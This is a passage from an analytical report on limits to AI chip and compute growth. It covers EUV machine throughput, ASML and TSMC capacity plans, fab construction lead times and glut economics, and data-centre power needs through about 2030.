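World chip production is too low for the average EUV machine to be processing anywhere near 230 wafers an hour. The previous sections put leading-edge logic at about 3.8 million wafers in 2025. At 20 passes each, a high estimate for the older processes, those wafers needed 76 million passes. If 275 machines had worked at 230 wafers an hour, they would have completed 499 million. DRAM would have had to account for the other 423 million, or 85 million wafers at five passes each. The world makes about 29 million DRAM wafers a year, according to the previous section's figures, and not all of them use EUV.

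At 75 wafers an hour, the same machines complete 163 million passes, which leaves enough for a plausible 17 million or so DRAM wafers. Patel's speed is therefore a reasonable average for the machines now in use. ASML's ratings are more useful for comparing models than for predicting their throughput in a fab.

### ASML's rising output

ASML's plans have changed quickly enough to overtake part of Patel's forecast. The table lists standard EUV machines, which the company calls low-NA. (NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect.)

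| Statement | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March | 70 | 80 | no figure, just over 100 by 2030 |
| ASML, April | at least 60 | at least 80 | |
| ASML, July | about 65 | about 85 | about 110, under study |
| ASML, October | | as planned in July | more than 110, under study |

In its July results, ASML (2026) gave the 2026 figure and announced 30 percent more capacity for 2027, with a further 30 percent under investigation for 2028. Analysts on the investor call put the resulting totals at 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, and ASML's managers used the same numbers in their answers. Patel's March forecast was slightly too high for 2026, but he thought ASML would only just pass 100 machines a year by 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion. By July, the company was preparing to pass 100 in 2028.

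ASML's quarterly sales figures can't yet confirm the EUV total. The company sold 67 new lithography systems in the first quarter of 2026, 86 in the second and 113 in the third, but these numbers combine EUV machines with the more numerous DUV ones.

In July, ASML's management thought 85 machines would fairly balance supply and demand in 2027, but by October it no longer did. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers" (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers had already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. These inquiries are not sales, and customers can still change their forecasts (Nordqvist, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, 2026).

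Patel expected EUV machines to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029. ASML's warning suggests the machines could start to limit some customers in 2027, although a shortage of cleanrooms may limit those customers first.

The newer machines also expose more wafers. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, estimated that shipping 30 percent more machines in 2027 than in 2026 will provide about 45 percent more wafer capacity (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). The average machine shipped in 2027 would therefore be about 12 percent more productive than one shipped in 2026.

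If ASML ships 65 machines in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in each of the next three years, the existing 275 will grow to 755 by the end of 2030. If practical speeds also rise from 75 wafers an hour to 84 for the 2027 machines and 95 for later ones, in line with ASML's figures, the ceiling becomes 252 gigawatts. Excluding machines delivered during 2030, which won't run for the whole year, the ceiling is 211 gigawatts. Patel's total is still about right, because the faster machines roughly make up for the ones he counted too early.

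### What AI can get out of them

The share of passes that goes to AI changes the result as much as any technical assumption.

| Assumptions | All passes | 50% for AI | 30% for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 207 GW | 103 GW | 62 GW |
| ASML's newer plans, including 2030 deliveries | 252 GW | 126 GW | 76 GW |
| Only 18,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt | 328 GW | 164 GW | 98 GW |
| Twice as much HBM per gigawatt | 148 GW | 74 GW | 44 GW |
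| ASML's rated speed of 230 wafers an hour | 635 GW | 317 GW | 190 GW |

The last row is unrealistic, for the reasons above. In the other rows, AI gets 44 to 164 gigawatts a year with 30 to 50 percent of the passes. By Patel's figures, Altman's 52 gigawatts would take half of AI's supply if AI had half the passes, and 84 percent if AI had 30 percent. Other companies would be unlikely to leave OpenAI that much.

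When wafers are scarce, the supply of compute depends on how much work each wafer's chips can do, and more efficient chips don't necessarily raise the ceiling in gigawatts. In the case with Patel's figures and half the passes, 103 gigawatts of Rubin chips provide 362 million H100e in 8-bit arithmetic. Suppose a later chip does twice as much work per watt. If Nvidia achieves this by doubling the chip's speed at the same power, the wafers still yield 103 gigawatts of chips, which now provide 725 million H100e. If it instead halves the power at the same speed, each gigawatt needs twice as many chips, so the ceiling drops to 52 gigawatts and the compute stays at 362 million H100e.

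The limit set by EUV machines is closer when measured in compute than in gigawatts. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year from 33 million H100e in 2026, they would reach about 1.3 billion in 2030. Patel's 207 gigawatts of Rubin chips, which would take every EUV pass in the world, would provide only 725 million. With half the passes, keeping up the trend would require chips that provide 3.6 times as much compute per wafer as Rubin. Rubin's 8-bit speed per GPU is about 3.6 times the B300's, so one more gain of that size before 2030 could be enough. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as the B300.

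### A much lower estimate from Enverus

*The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) summarises a forecast by Enverus, an energy analytics company, that AI chip production will grow from about 1.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 25 gigawatts in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. The 25-gigawatt figure is an eighth of Patel's ceiling. Enverus puts AI's share of all EUV passes at 20 to 25 percent in 2025 and about 30 percent in 2030.

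That share explains much of the gap. If AI gets 30 percent of the passes, Patel's figure falls to 62 gigawatts, still two and a half times the Enverus estimate. To reach its estimate with Patel's 700 machines at 75 wafers an hour, Enverus would have to assume about 5 million passes per gigawatt. With his 2 million passes per gigawatt, it would have to assume only about 280 machines in 2030, roughly as many as exist today. Enverus sells its full report and has not made either number public.

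The two may also define a gigawatt differently. Epoch AI counts 1.6 million H100e of chips sold before 2024, which would draw about 1.1 gigawatts alone and twice that with the rest of the data centre. Enverus' figure of 1.2 gigawatts for 2023 is closer to the power of the chips alone, which weakly suggests that it leaves out supporting equipment, though a single year's figure can match by accident. If so, its range for 2030 corresponds to 36 to 70 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which includes the 62 gigawatts.

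Even on that reading, 25 gigawatts looks low. If the computing power extrapolated for 2026, 33 million H100e, came entirely from B300s, which need about 2 kilowatts each with supporting equipment, it would require 26 gigawatts. The chips alone would draw 13 gigawatts or more. Enverus' central estimate would then mean that AI chip production at most doubles between 2026 and 2030 if the estimate covers only the chips, or doesn't grow at all if it includes supporting equipment. Patel estimated that the United States alone would add about 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026.

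Enverus reasons that existing machines are already committed to other products, and Kearl argues in *Scarcity of the EUV Lithography Machine, Infinite Demand* that AI output can grow only as new EUV machines arrive in the fabs that serve it. N3 is a counterexample, since phone and PC chips are losing most of their share of it within two years. Some of those chips are moving to N2, which also needs EUV, so AI's share of all EUV passes will rise more slowly than its share of N3. But if AI customers keep outbidding others, 30 percent of passes in 2030 is probably too low. Half seems a better central guess, although neither Patel nor Enverus has estimated that figure.

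### What limits ASML

An EUV machine has four main parts, each with its own supply chain. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego. A plant in Connecticut makes the stage that carries the mask. The optics and the stage that carries the wafer come from Europe, and the German company Carl Zeiss makes the most important optical parts.

The light source has to hit tiny droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. Patel describes three laser pulses per droplet, two to spread the tin into the right shape and a third to make it give off EUV light. Curved mirrors then direct the light to the mask and the wafer. By his count, each machine needs about 18 mirrors, so increasing production from 65 to 110 machines a year requires increasing the supply of mirrors from about 1,200 to 2,000 a year. A small flaw in a mirror's coating or curvature can ruin it. He guesses that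 Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people doing this work, and their skills take years to learn.

The stages that carry the mask and the wafer are also hard to make. They move in opposite directions at high acceleration while the machine exposes each field. Successive patterns have to line up to within about three nanometres, so each stage has to be more accurate than that. ASML assembles and tests the machine in the Netherlands, then takes it apart and flies it to the customer on several planes. Reassembly and testing take many months.

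On the July call, Fouquet said that ASML had enough space in its existing buildings to reach its planned numbers for 2027 and 2028, and that the question was how fast it could do so. An optical part can also end a product line. According to Benzinga's transcript, the older NXE:3600D uses its own version of Zeiss' optics, and ASML expected to build nearly all the last machines in 2026, even though an analyst suggested that N3 would sustain demand for the model. Patel thinks suppliers such as Zeiss could grow faster but don't believe the demand will last, and the chip industry's history gives them reason for caution.

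Upgrading machines already in fabs is quicker than building new ones. ASML (2026) says that many upgrades are mostly software and interrupt production only briefly. Servicing and upgrades brought the company €3.3 billion in the third quarter. If upgrades increased speed by 10 percent across the 340 machines in place at the end of 2026, they would add as much capacity as 34 new machines, about half of that year's shipments.

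ASML's High NA machines could also reduce the number of passes because they print finer patterns. Chipmakers have reported replacing three EUV masks with one. If two High NA passes replaced six of the 20 standard passes, 700 standard machines would have enough capacity for about 248 gigawatts, provided chipmakers also bought enough High NA machines. Intel has started using High NA for some PC processors. An analyst on the July call said that TSMC considers the machines too expensive, so they may do little to increase AI chip production by 2030.

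### Older processes and other fabs

The nearest substitute for N3 is the generation before it. Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre process, and Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin chips in 2026. ASML's customers are adding capacity at 5 and 4 nanometres as well as at 3. The 5- and 4-nanometre wafers relieve the shortage of N3, but making them still requires EUV.

Samsung and Intel could also take orders that TSMC can't fill. Samsung has won part of the production of two Tesla AI chips and supplies some of Nvidia's data-centre products. Intel has the support of the US government. Both companies buy their EUV machines from ASML, as TSMC does, so they can ease a shortage of cleanroom space at TSMC but not a shortage of EUV machines.

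Fabs can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV, as Chinese manufacturers do. Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the interview that the world could use that process to make chips for another 50 or 100 gigawatts of computing capacity. Each die in Nvidia's Rubin GPU is 6.4 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as the A100, a 7-nanometre Nvidia chip from 2020 with a die of similar size. The A100 reaches 312 teraFLOP/s, and a Rubin GPU reaches 4,000 with two dies.

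Suppose AI received all of 150,000 7-nanometre wafers a month, the rough figure used in the interview. These older wafers would add about 8 million H100e a year if Rubin needs 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, or about 25 million if it needs only 18,000. That is between a quarter and three quarters of estimated AI chip sales in 2026, but the fabs would have to stop making everything else. Chips like the A100 would also use about four times as much electricity as Rubin for the same 16-bit work. A newer design would do better, especially with shorter number formats.

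Dylan Patel objects that comparing chips by operations per second understates the loss. Large models run on many chips at once, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has spread one model over 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. With smaller transistors, each chip can do more of the work itself, so less data has to cross the slower links. As evidence, Patel cites inference tests in which Blackwell was about 20 times as fast as Hopper, a much larger gap than the difference in their ratings.

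But Patel himself says that Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process, so the 20-fold gap shows how much design and networking can achieve without smaller transistors. Engineers could bring some of those improvements to a new 7-nanometre chip, as Huawei has done by joining two dies in a package. Patel accepts this, and thinks the world may turn to older fabs if compute becomes valuable enough.

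Using 7-nanometre processors would save only part of the EUV capacity, because memory needs it too. Rubin's DRAM accounts for around 0.8 million of the 2 million EUV passes per gigawatt, and a 7-nanometre processor with the same memory would still need those 0.8 million. To avoid EUV altogether, memory makers would also have to return to older processes, which produce fewer bits per wafer.

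## Why chip suppliers add capacity slowly

A chipmaker that decides to build a fab will get few wafers from it for two or three years, and may need four or five to reach full output. Before committing, it also has to believe that demand will last long enough to pay for the plant. TSMC was not convinced of that in 2023 and 2024, which partly caused the wafer shortage of 2026.

### From decision to full output

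SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. The company first needs a site, permits and electricity. Builders then put up the shell and the cleanroom, and engineers install the machines, run test wafers, trace the defects and adjust the process. A wafer spends months in the fab, so each round of testing and correction is slow. Construction of TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by January 2026, but 张 reports that volume production will start in the third quarter of 2027, at least 17 months later.

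A new fab adds little supply at first because it processes few wafers and many of the dies are defective. Suppose a fab designed for 30,000 wafers a month starts with 5,000, each holding 67 dies, and 40 percent of the dies work. It makes 134,000 working dies a month. At full volume and a 70 percent yield, it would make 1.4 million, more than ten times as many. A fab that copies a mature process starts with a yield higher than 40 percent.

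Published estimates of the time needed to build a fab range from under two years to five, mostly because they use different start and end points. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a study by VerWey of 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020, which found 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. Many of those fabs were simpler than today's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years. Epoch AI gives four to five years for a leading-edge fab because it includes permits and other preparation before construction.

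| Way to add capacity | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| More packaging tools in an existing building | 7–9 months for delivery, plus installation |
| Major upgrade of an existing fab | 2 years, including 12–18 months for equipment |
| New fab | 3–5 years to full output |
| New process, with the fabs for it | 5–7 years |

The difference between the first row and the third explains why packaging capacity could nearly double in a year while wafer capacity could not. Packaging loses some of this speed advantage when it needs a new building. In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona.

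TSMC can sometimes beat its own timetable. In July it announced plans for three new N3 fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. By October it had added another in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, at most about two years after the July announcement. However, TSMC may have prepared the site earlier, and the date is for the start of production, not full output.

### Spending now, wafers in 2028

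TSMC's capital expenditure was flat for years before it jumped. The 2021 to 2023 figures below are calculated from multi-year totals in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

| Year | TSMC's capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | about $33 billion a year on average |
| 2023 | about $30 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
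| 2026, January guidance | $52–56 billion |
| 2026, July guidance | $60–64 billion |
| 2027, analysts' forecasts | $75 billion on average; Goldman Sachs 85, UBS 90 |

In October, TSMC raised its sales forecast again but left its 2026 capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It has given no figure for 2027 and has said only that it will spend much more from 2026 to 2028 than it did in the previous three years.

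Wei told investors in January that the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. He expected most of the increase in 2028 and 2029. By the same reasoning, the supply of wafers in 2026 depends largely on what TSMC spent in 2023 and 2024, when its budget was half its current size. The capacity added in 2028 and 2029 could be much larger, but not twice as large, because a unit of 2-nanometre capacity costs substantially more than a unit of N3 capacity.

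Until then, TSMC is getting more out of its existing fabs by converting 5-nanometre equipment to N3, sharing work between processes and raising the output of its production lines. These measures increase supply within months, but only by a limited amount.

### What a glut would cost

A new fab can cost tens of billions of dollars (Fortune, 2026), and its owner spends most of that before the first sale. Suppose a hypothetical fab costs $20 billion and can process 600,000 wafers a year. Its owner writes off the cost over five years, or $4 billion a year. Running the fab costs another $1 billion a year plus $2,000 per wafer.

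| Situation | Wafers sold | Price | Revenue | Running costs | Annual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 600,000 | $20,000 | $12.0 billion | $2.2 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Half full | 300,000 | $20,000 | $6.0 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Half full, price down 30% | 300,000 | $14,000 | $4.2 billion | $1.6 billion | –$1.4 billion |
| Full, price down 60% | 600,000 | $8,000 | $4.8 billion | $2.2 billion | –$1.4 billion |

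The fab earns back its cost in about two years of production if it is full and prices hold, but takes almost eight years in either of the bad cases. The price fall in the last row is the same size as the one that followed the memory industry's building boom of the 1990s. Logic prices are steadier than memory prices, but the row also shows why gluts last. Each extra wafer still brings in $8,000 and adds only $2,000 in running costs, so the owner keeps producing even when the market has too many wafers.

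On these numbers alone, though, a supplier that expected either the first row or the third to hold for all five years should build unless it thought the bad outcome more than 80 percent likely. (This ignores the cost of capital, which would lower the threshold.) But TSMC already owns many fabs. If it had ten like this one and the extra supply lowered prices by 5 percent everywhere, the old fabs would together lose $6 billion a year, more than the new one could earn. A dominant supplier therefore has a reason to build less than its customers want even when it isn't especially afraid of a crash.

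Demand is also hard to judge from orders. In July Wei said he believed what each customer told him, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." Honest forecasts can add up to more than the market needs. If three chip designers each expect to win half of a market that needs 600,000 wafers, they will ask for 900,000 in total. A supplier that builds for all three will run its fabs at 67 percent of capacity, below the 69 percent the example fab needs to break even if prices fall 30 percent. Double ordering, as happened during the pandemic, makes the problem worse.

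In January, Wei said he was "very nervous" about the investment and that a careless one would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent months questioning the cloud companies about their finances and what they gained from AI. TSMC has since sent its own teams to check construction and power at American data centres, so that its chips won't end up in storage.

### Moving the risk to buyers

A cautious supplier may build if customers sign a long-term contract. Suppose customers of the example fab commit to paying for 360,000 wafers a year at $20,000 each, whether they need them or not. In the third situation, they take only 300,000 wafers, which would cost $4.2 billion at the market price, but still pay $7.2 billion. The fab makes a profit of $1.6 billion instead of a loss of $1.4 billion, and the buyers bear the $3 billion difference.

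A contract doesn't protect the supplier if the buyer can't pay, so suppliers may also ask for money in advance. With a $5 billion deposit, the supplier has only $15 billion of its own money at stake. Nvidia's non-cancellable orders for N3 and memory customers' offers to pay for production lines at SK hynix both shift risk from the supplier to the buyer.

Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, a newsletter article from January 2026, argues that when TSMC avoids a glut by building too little, it shifts the risk to the cloud companies, which lose the revenue they could have earned with more chips. This loss is harder to see than an idle fab, but it may be larger. Dylan Patel's figures from the previous section support this. A gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion and uses 55,000 N3 wafers, for which TSMC would receive about $1.1 billion at $20,000 each. The example fab could supply 11 gigawatts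 a year, or about $545 billion worth of data centres. Covering the fab's $1.4 billion loss in a bad year would cost little by comparison.

TSMC raised its 2026 budget by about $8 billion within six months, citing growing demand from AI agents. Stratechery's conclusion that pleading with TSMC won't help, and that only competition from Samsung or Intel will make it build faster, now looks too strong. Competition may have contributed, though. Wei said in October that TSMC didn't want to leave business to others, and the company is discussing cooperation with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, on condition that TSMC operates it. But customers can't create a strong rival quickly. Wei says it takes two to three years to learn to use a new process fully and design a product for it, then one to two more to increase production.

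### Skilled workers

New fabs also need people to build and run them. The Semiconductor Industry Association expects the United States to be short of 67,000 chip workers by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis*. The article also gives shortfalls of over 100,000 engineers in Europe and over 200,000 people in the Asia-Pacific region. McKinsey's *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap* puts the American gap at 59,000 to 146,000 by 2029. The wide range suggests that the forecasts depend heavily on how many planned fabs go ahead and how many trainees stay in the industry. When an analyst asked TSMC in January whether a lack of engineers was slowing its expansion, Wei talked about construction times and productivity and didn't mention engineers.

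In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that shortages of skilled workers make it unlikely that chip manufacturing will provide more than 10^36 FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034. They think this makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely, but they still consider a significant expansion of chip production plausible.

The limit is very loose. If it means all the operations that the world's chips could perform up to then, it converts to H100-years (the work of one H100 running at its peak speed for a year) as follows:

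10^36 FLOP ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds) = 1.6 × 10^13 H100-years

That is 16 trillion H100-years in 8-bit arithmetic, or 32 trillion in 16-bit. By the earlier extrapolation, the world had roughly 53 million H100e at the end of 2026. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2034, it would reach 81 billion H100e. Over those eight years it could perform about 88 billion H100-years of work, around half a percent of the 8-bit limit.

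To reach 10^36 FLOP, the stock would have to grow about fivefold every year for eight years, ending at about 26 trillion H100e. Lithography would stop this growth long before a shortage of workers would, since Patel's EUV ceiling for 2030 is only 725 million H100e of Rubin chips a year. The finding by Negele and colleagues therefore rules out only the most explosive scenarios. A local shortage, such as one among the few specialists who make ASML's mirrors, could matter much sooner.

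### Do longer lead times slow the growth of compute?

Epoch AI made a more immediate case for a slowdown in an essay using mid-2025 figures. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to expand in steps, checking the results of each before paying for the next. Larger steps also take longer. A developer can rent $30 million of compute almost at once, but at $1 billion it has to buy chips and wait about half a year. Several billion dollars of compute requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years, and $300 billion requires new fabs and takes four to five years. Across this range, compute grows 10,000-fold, so the wait lengthens by about a year for every tenfold increase.

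OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030 on the old trend, but only around 2035 with longer lead times. A simple formula comes close to both dates. Let n be the number of 2.2-fold steps needed, and d the years of extra waiting for each tenfold increase. If each step takes one year plus the extra lead time built up so far, then:

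years needed = n + d × log₁₀(2.2) × n² ÷ 2

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 5.3 steps.

| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Trillion-dollar stock |
|---|---|
| None | late 2030 |
| 4 months | mid-2032 |
| 8 months | early 2034 |
| 12 months | late 2035 |

The result is sensitive to d, and the essay uses inconsistent values for it. The essay's best estimate is one year, but its discussion of uncertainty compares four months with eight. An effect one third as large as assumed would still delay the trillion-dollar stock by more than a year and a half.

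Spending since then doesn't show the predicted slowdown. World sales of compute have kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. TSMC's capital expenditure grew 37 percent in 2025 and will grow about 50 percent in 2026. The analysts' average forecast for 2027 implies growth of only about 20 percent, but UBS's implies 45 percent.

Firms also don't always wait for results from one expansion before committing to the next. TSMC committed to more fabs in July and October, before the fabs in January's budget could have produced anything. It judged demand by cloud companies' quarterly revenue from the chips they already had. Buyers do sometimes pause. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft slowed some early-stage projects and that Meta, Amazon and Google cut GPU orders. Those pauses were too short or too small to change the trend.

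But the trend has continued mainly because AI didn't yet need many new fabs. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) estimated that Nvidia's production in early 2023 took roughly 20,000 wafers a year. In 2025 the four US designers used around 400,000. The first figure covers only Nvidia, but the other three designers can account for only a small part of the twentyfold increase. Most of the wafers used in 2025 came from capacity that would otherwise have made other products.

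The industry association SEMI projected in 2025 that advanced wafer capacity would grow 14 percent a year to 2028, from 982,000 wafers a month, according to I-Connect007's *SEMI Forecasts 69% Growth in Advanced Chipmaking Capacity Through 2028*. TSMC has raised its spending since then, so the projection may be too low. The table is based on the assumptions that capacity grows 14 percent a year and that AI's share of leading-edge wafers rises from 10 percent in 2025 to 50 percent in 2028 and 100 percent in 2031.

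| | 2025 to 2028 | 2028 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute sales at 2.5-fold a year | 15.6 times | 15.6 times |
| From more wafer capacity | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| From a larger share for AI | 5 times | 2 times |
| Needed from more compute per wafer | 2.1 times | 5.3 times |

Chip designers need to do little in the first period, since Rubin alone offers 3.5 times the B300's 8-bit speed per GPU. They need to do much more in the second, even if no phone or PC gets a leading-edge chip, which is impossible. Epoch AI's mechanism is therefore likely to matter, but probably later than the essay suggests, once AI companies have taken most of the wafers they can from other buyers.

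The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that chip production will be a significant constraint but is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030 if investment continues. These models could keep growing at that pace even if total compute grew more slowly, because a few developers can increase their share of the world's chips.

### Could AI speed up chip manufacturing?

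AI systems might shorten these lead times by doing the planning, engineering and analysis. The main objection is that this work takes up only part of the time. Concrete has to harden, machines have to arrive, and a wafer has to go through every step before anyone can see which dies failed. The next table shows what would happen if AI did the intellectual work ten times faster and the physical work took as long as it does now. The stages roughly follow the timetable above, but the shares are invented.

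| Stage | Now | Intellectual share | With faster AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and permits | 12 months | 75% | 4 months |
| Construction and machines | 30 months | 10% | 27 months |
| Tuning and ramp-up | 18 months | 40% | 12 months |
| Total | 60 months | | 43 months |

Even infinitely fast thinking would only reduce the total to 41 months. Opening fabs sooner also wouldn't permanently speed up growth. If every fab opened 17 months sooner and capacity were growing 14 percent a year, the world would have about 21 percent more capacity at any given date, but capacity would still grow at 14 percent. Raising that rate requires more machines each year, and ASML's suppliers have physical limits too, so a fab that is ready early may have to wait for its EUV machines.

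Physical work can go faster when someone pays enough. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI considers one to two years typical for a project of that size. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money, and robots might eventually speed up construction. But a fab is much harder to rush than a data centre. *GATE* models this difficulty as a steep extra cost for fast expansion. Doubling the speed of expansion multiplies that extra cost by four for ordinary capital and by 8 to 32 for compute. These multipliers are the modellers' assumptions, not measurements.

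Better simulation could also reduce the number of test wafers engineers need. This would shorten the physical part of the tuning stage, which the table treats as fixed. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because hundreds of process steps affect one another and some defects appear only at high volume.

AI can also raise output without new fabs. Wei said in January that TSMC's use of AI had improved its fabs' productivity by 1 or 2 percent. Two percent of the about 3.8 million leading-edge wafers made in 2025 is 76,000, more than Patel's estimate of the N3 wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips. AI could add more compute by improving chip design. If it helped designers double the work each wafer's chips can do, the effect on compute would be the same as doubling the number of leading-edge fabs, although new designs still need time to reach production.

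The delay before construction starts may be the one that AI could shorten most. TSMC's spending stayed flat for two years after ChatGPT appeared because the company was not convinced that demand would last. If AI systems earned enough to remove that doubt, suppliers would order machines and start building sooner, even if fabs still took as long to build.

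## Data centres, electric power and the money to build them

Data centre builders also face shortages of turbines, transformers and grid connections. The largest cloud companies now spend more on construction and chips than their businesses bring in.

### From a chip count to site power

While builders put up the data centre's shell, a utility connects the site to the grid or the owner installs generators. Transformers lower the voltage, and other equipment converts the power to the direct current that chips need. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which pipes carry from the racks to cooling equipment outside. Technicians then wire the racks into a network. Patel puts networking at 15 to 20 percent of a cluster's cost.

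Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), went from no compute in February 2025 to 560,000 H100e in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. Installing the chips also takes time. Patel says technicians have to pull out about 15 percent of newly installed Blackwell chips, either to plug them in again or to send them back. Some cloud companies need six months to get new GPUs running.

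The power a site needs follows from its chips:

site power = chips × server power per chip × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other owners. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that an H100, which is rated at 700 watts, needs 1,700 watts of site power once servers, networking and cooling are included. By that estimate, the 16,000 H100s that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model needed about 27 megawatts.

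A site with its own gas generators needs more generating capacity than it uses, because generators break down and the load varies. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates the excess at 30 to 70 percent. The table uses Nvidia's design value of 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin GPU.

| 100,000 chips | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 170 MW | 250 MW |
| Gas generators, if the site has no grid connection | 221–289 MW | 325–425 MW |
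| Compute (8-bit) | 100,000 H100e | 880,000 H100e |
| Compute per megawatt of site power | 590 H100e | 3,500 H100e |

An AI data centre's power demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, so owners need batteries to smooth it. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030.

The supply of construction workers is another limit. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, recalled that about 5,000 people worked at peak on OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 417,000 workers. By his count, the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel calls labour a "humongous" constraint. He expects builders to ease it by paying more and by ordering large sections of data centres ready-made from factories in Asia.

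### The largest single sites

Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site doubled every seven months from August 2024 to June 2026. The last three rows of the table show plans as of June 2026.

| Date | Site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 690,000 |
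| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (planned) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (planned) | Google, Goodnight | 2.0 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta, Hyperion | 3.7 million |

If the record kept doubling every seven months from May 2026, it would reach about 5 million H100e in January 2028. Hyperion's planned 3.7 million would mean doubling about every eight and a half months. The plans therefore suggest a mild slowdown, unless builders speed up or add sites that Epoch AI isn't tracking yet.

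The record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Compute at the largest site grew about 3.3-fold a year while its power grew about 2.3-fold, so each watt supported roughly 1.4 times as much compute as a year earlier.

New Carlisle had the most IT power in November 2026, at 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and Abilene 824. The order is uncertain because about one in five of these estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. The order also depends on the measure. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by compute, and with Epoch AI's default PUE values, Colossus 2 would need about 1,320 megawatts of site power and New Carlisle 1,240. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts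 of IT power in the second quarter of 2028.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, with data on 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each year, the 16-bit speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold, their power needs doubled and their hardware costs grew 1.9-fold. Half of the growth in speed came from more chips and half from faster ones. The leading system in March 2025, Colossus 1, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. If these trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts.

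The power trend reported by Pilz and colleagues has held so far. Doubling every year from 300 megawatts gives about 950 megawatts in November 2026, slightly less than the largest sites then needed, and 2.7 gigawatts in the spring of 2028, which is what Fairwater Wisconsin would need at a PUE of 1.2. Reaching 9 gigawatts would then take another 3.3-fold increase in two years. They considered power the main obstacle, and thought companies might get around it by splitting training across several sites.

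The cost projection, which works out at $22 billion per gigawatt, leaves out buildings and power equipment. A whole site now costs about $50 billion per gigawatt, so 9 gigawatts would cost about $450 billion at today's prices.

### Power first or chips first

Epoch AI's 2024 study concluded that power would probably limit the growth of AI training before chip production did. It expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts to be possible by 2030. For training across several sites, it estimated how much power one American company could gather:

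- US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts, which would grow 15 percent a year to 90 gigawatts in 2030.
- Ordinary computing would need 60 of those, leaving 30 gigawatts for AI.
- The largest company would have a third of AI's share and could use 80 percent of it for one training run, or about 8 gigawatts.

Allowing for uncertainty in these inputs widened the result to between 2 and 45 gigawatts.

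The study based its growth rate on forecasts from utilities and analysts, and builders have since moved much faster. Patel expected the United States to add 20 gigawatts of IT capacity in 2026 alone, two thirds of what the study's central case projected for all American AI data centres in 2030.

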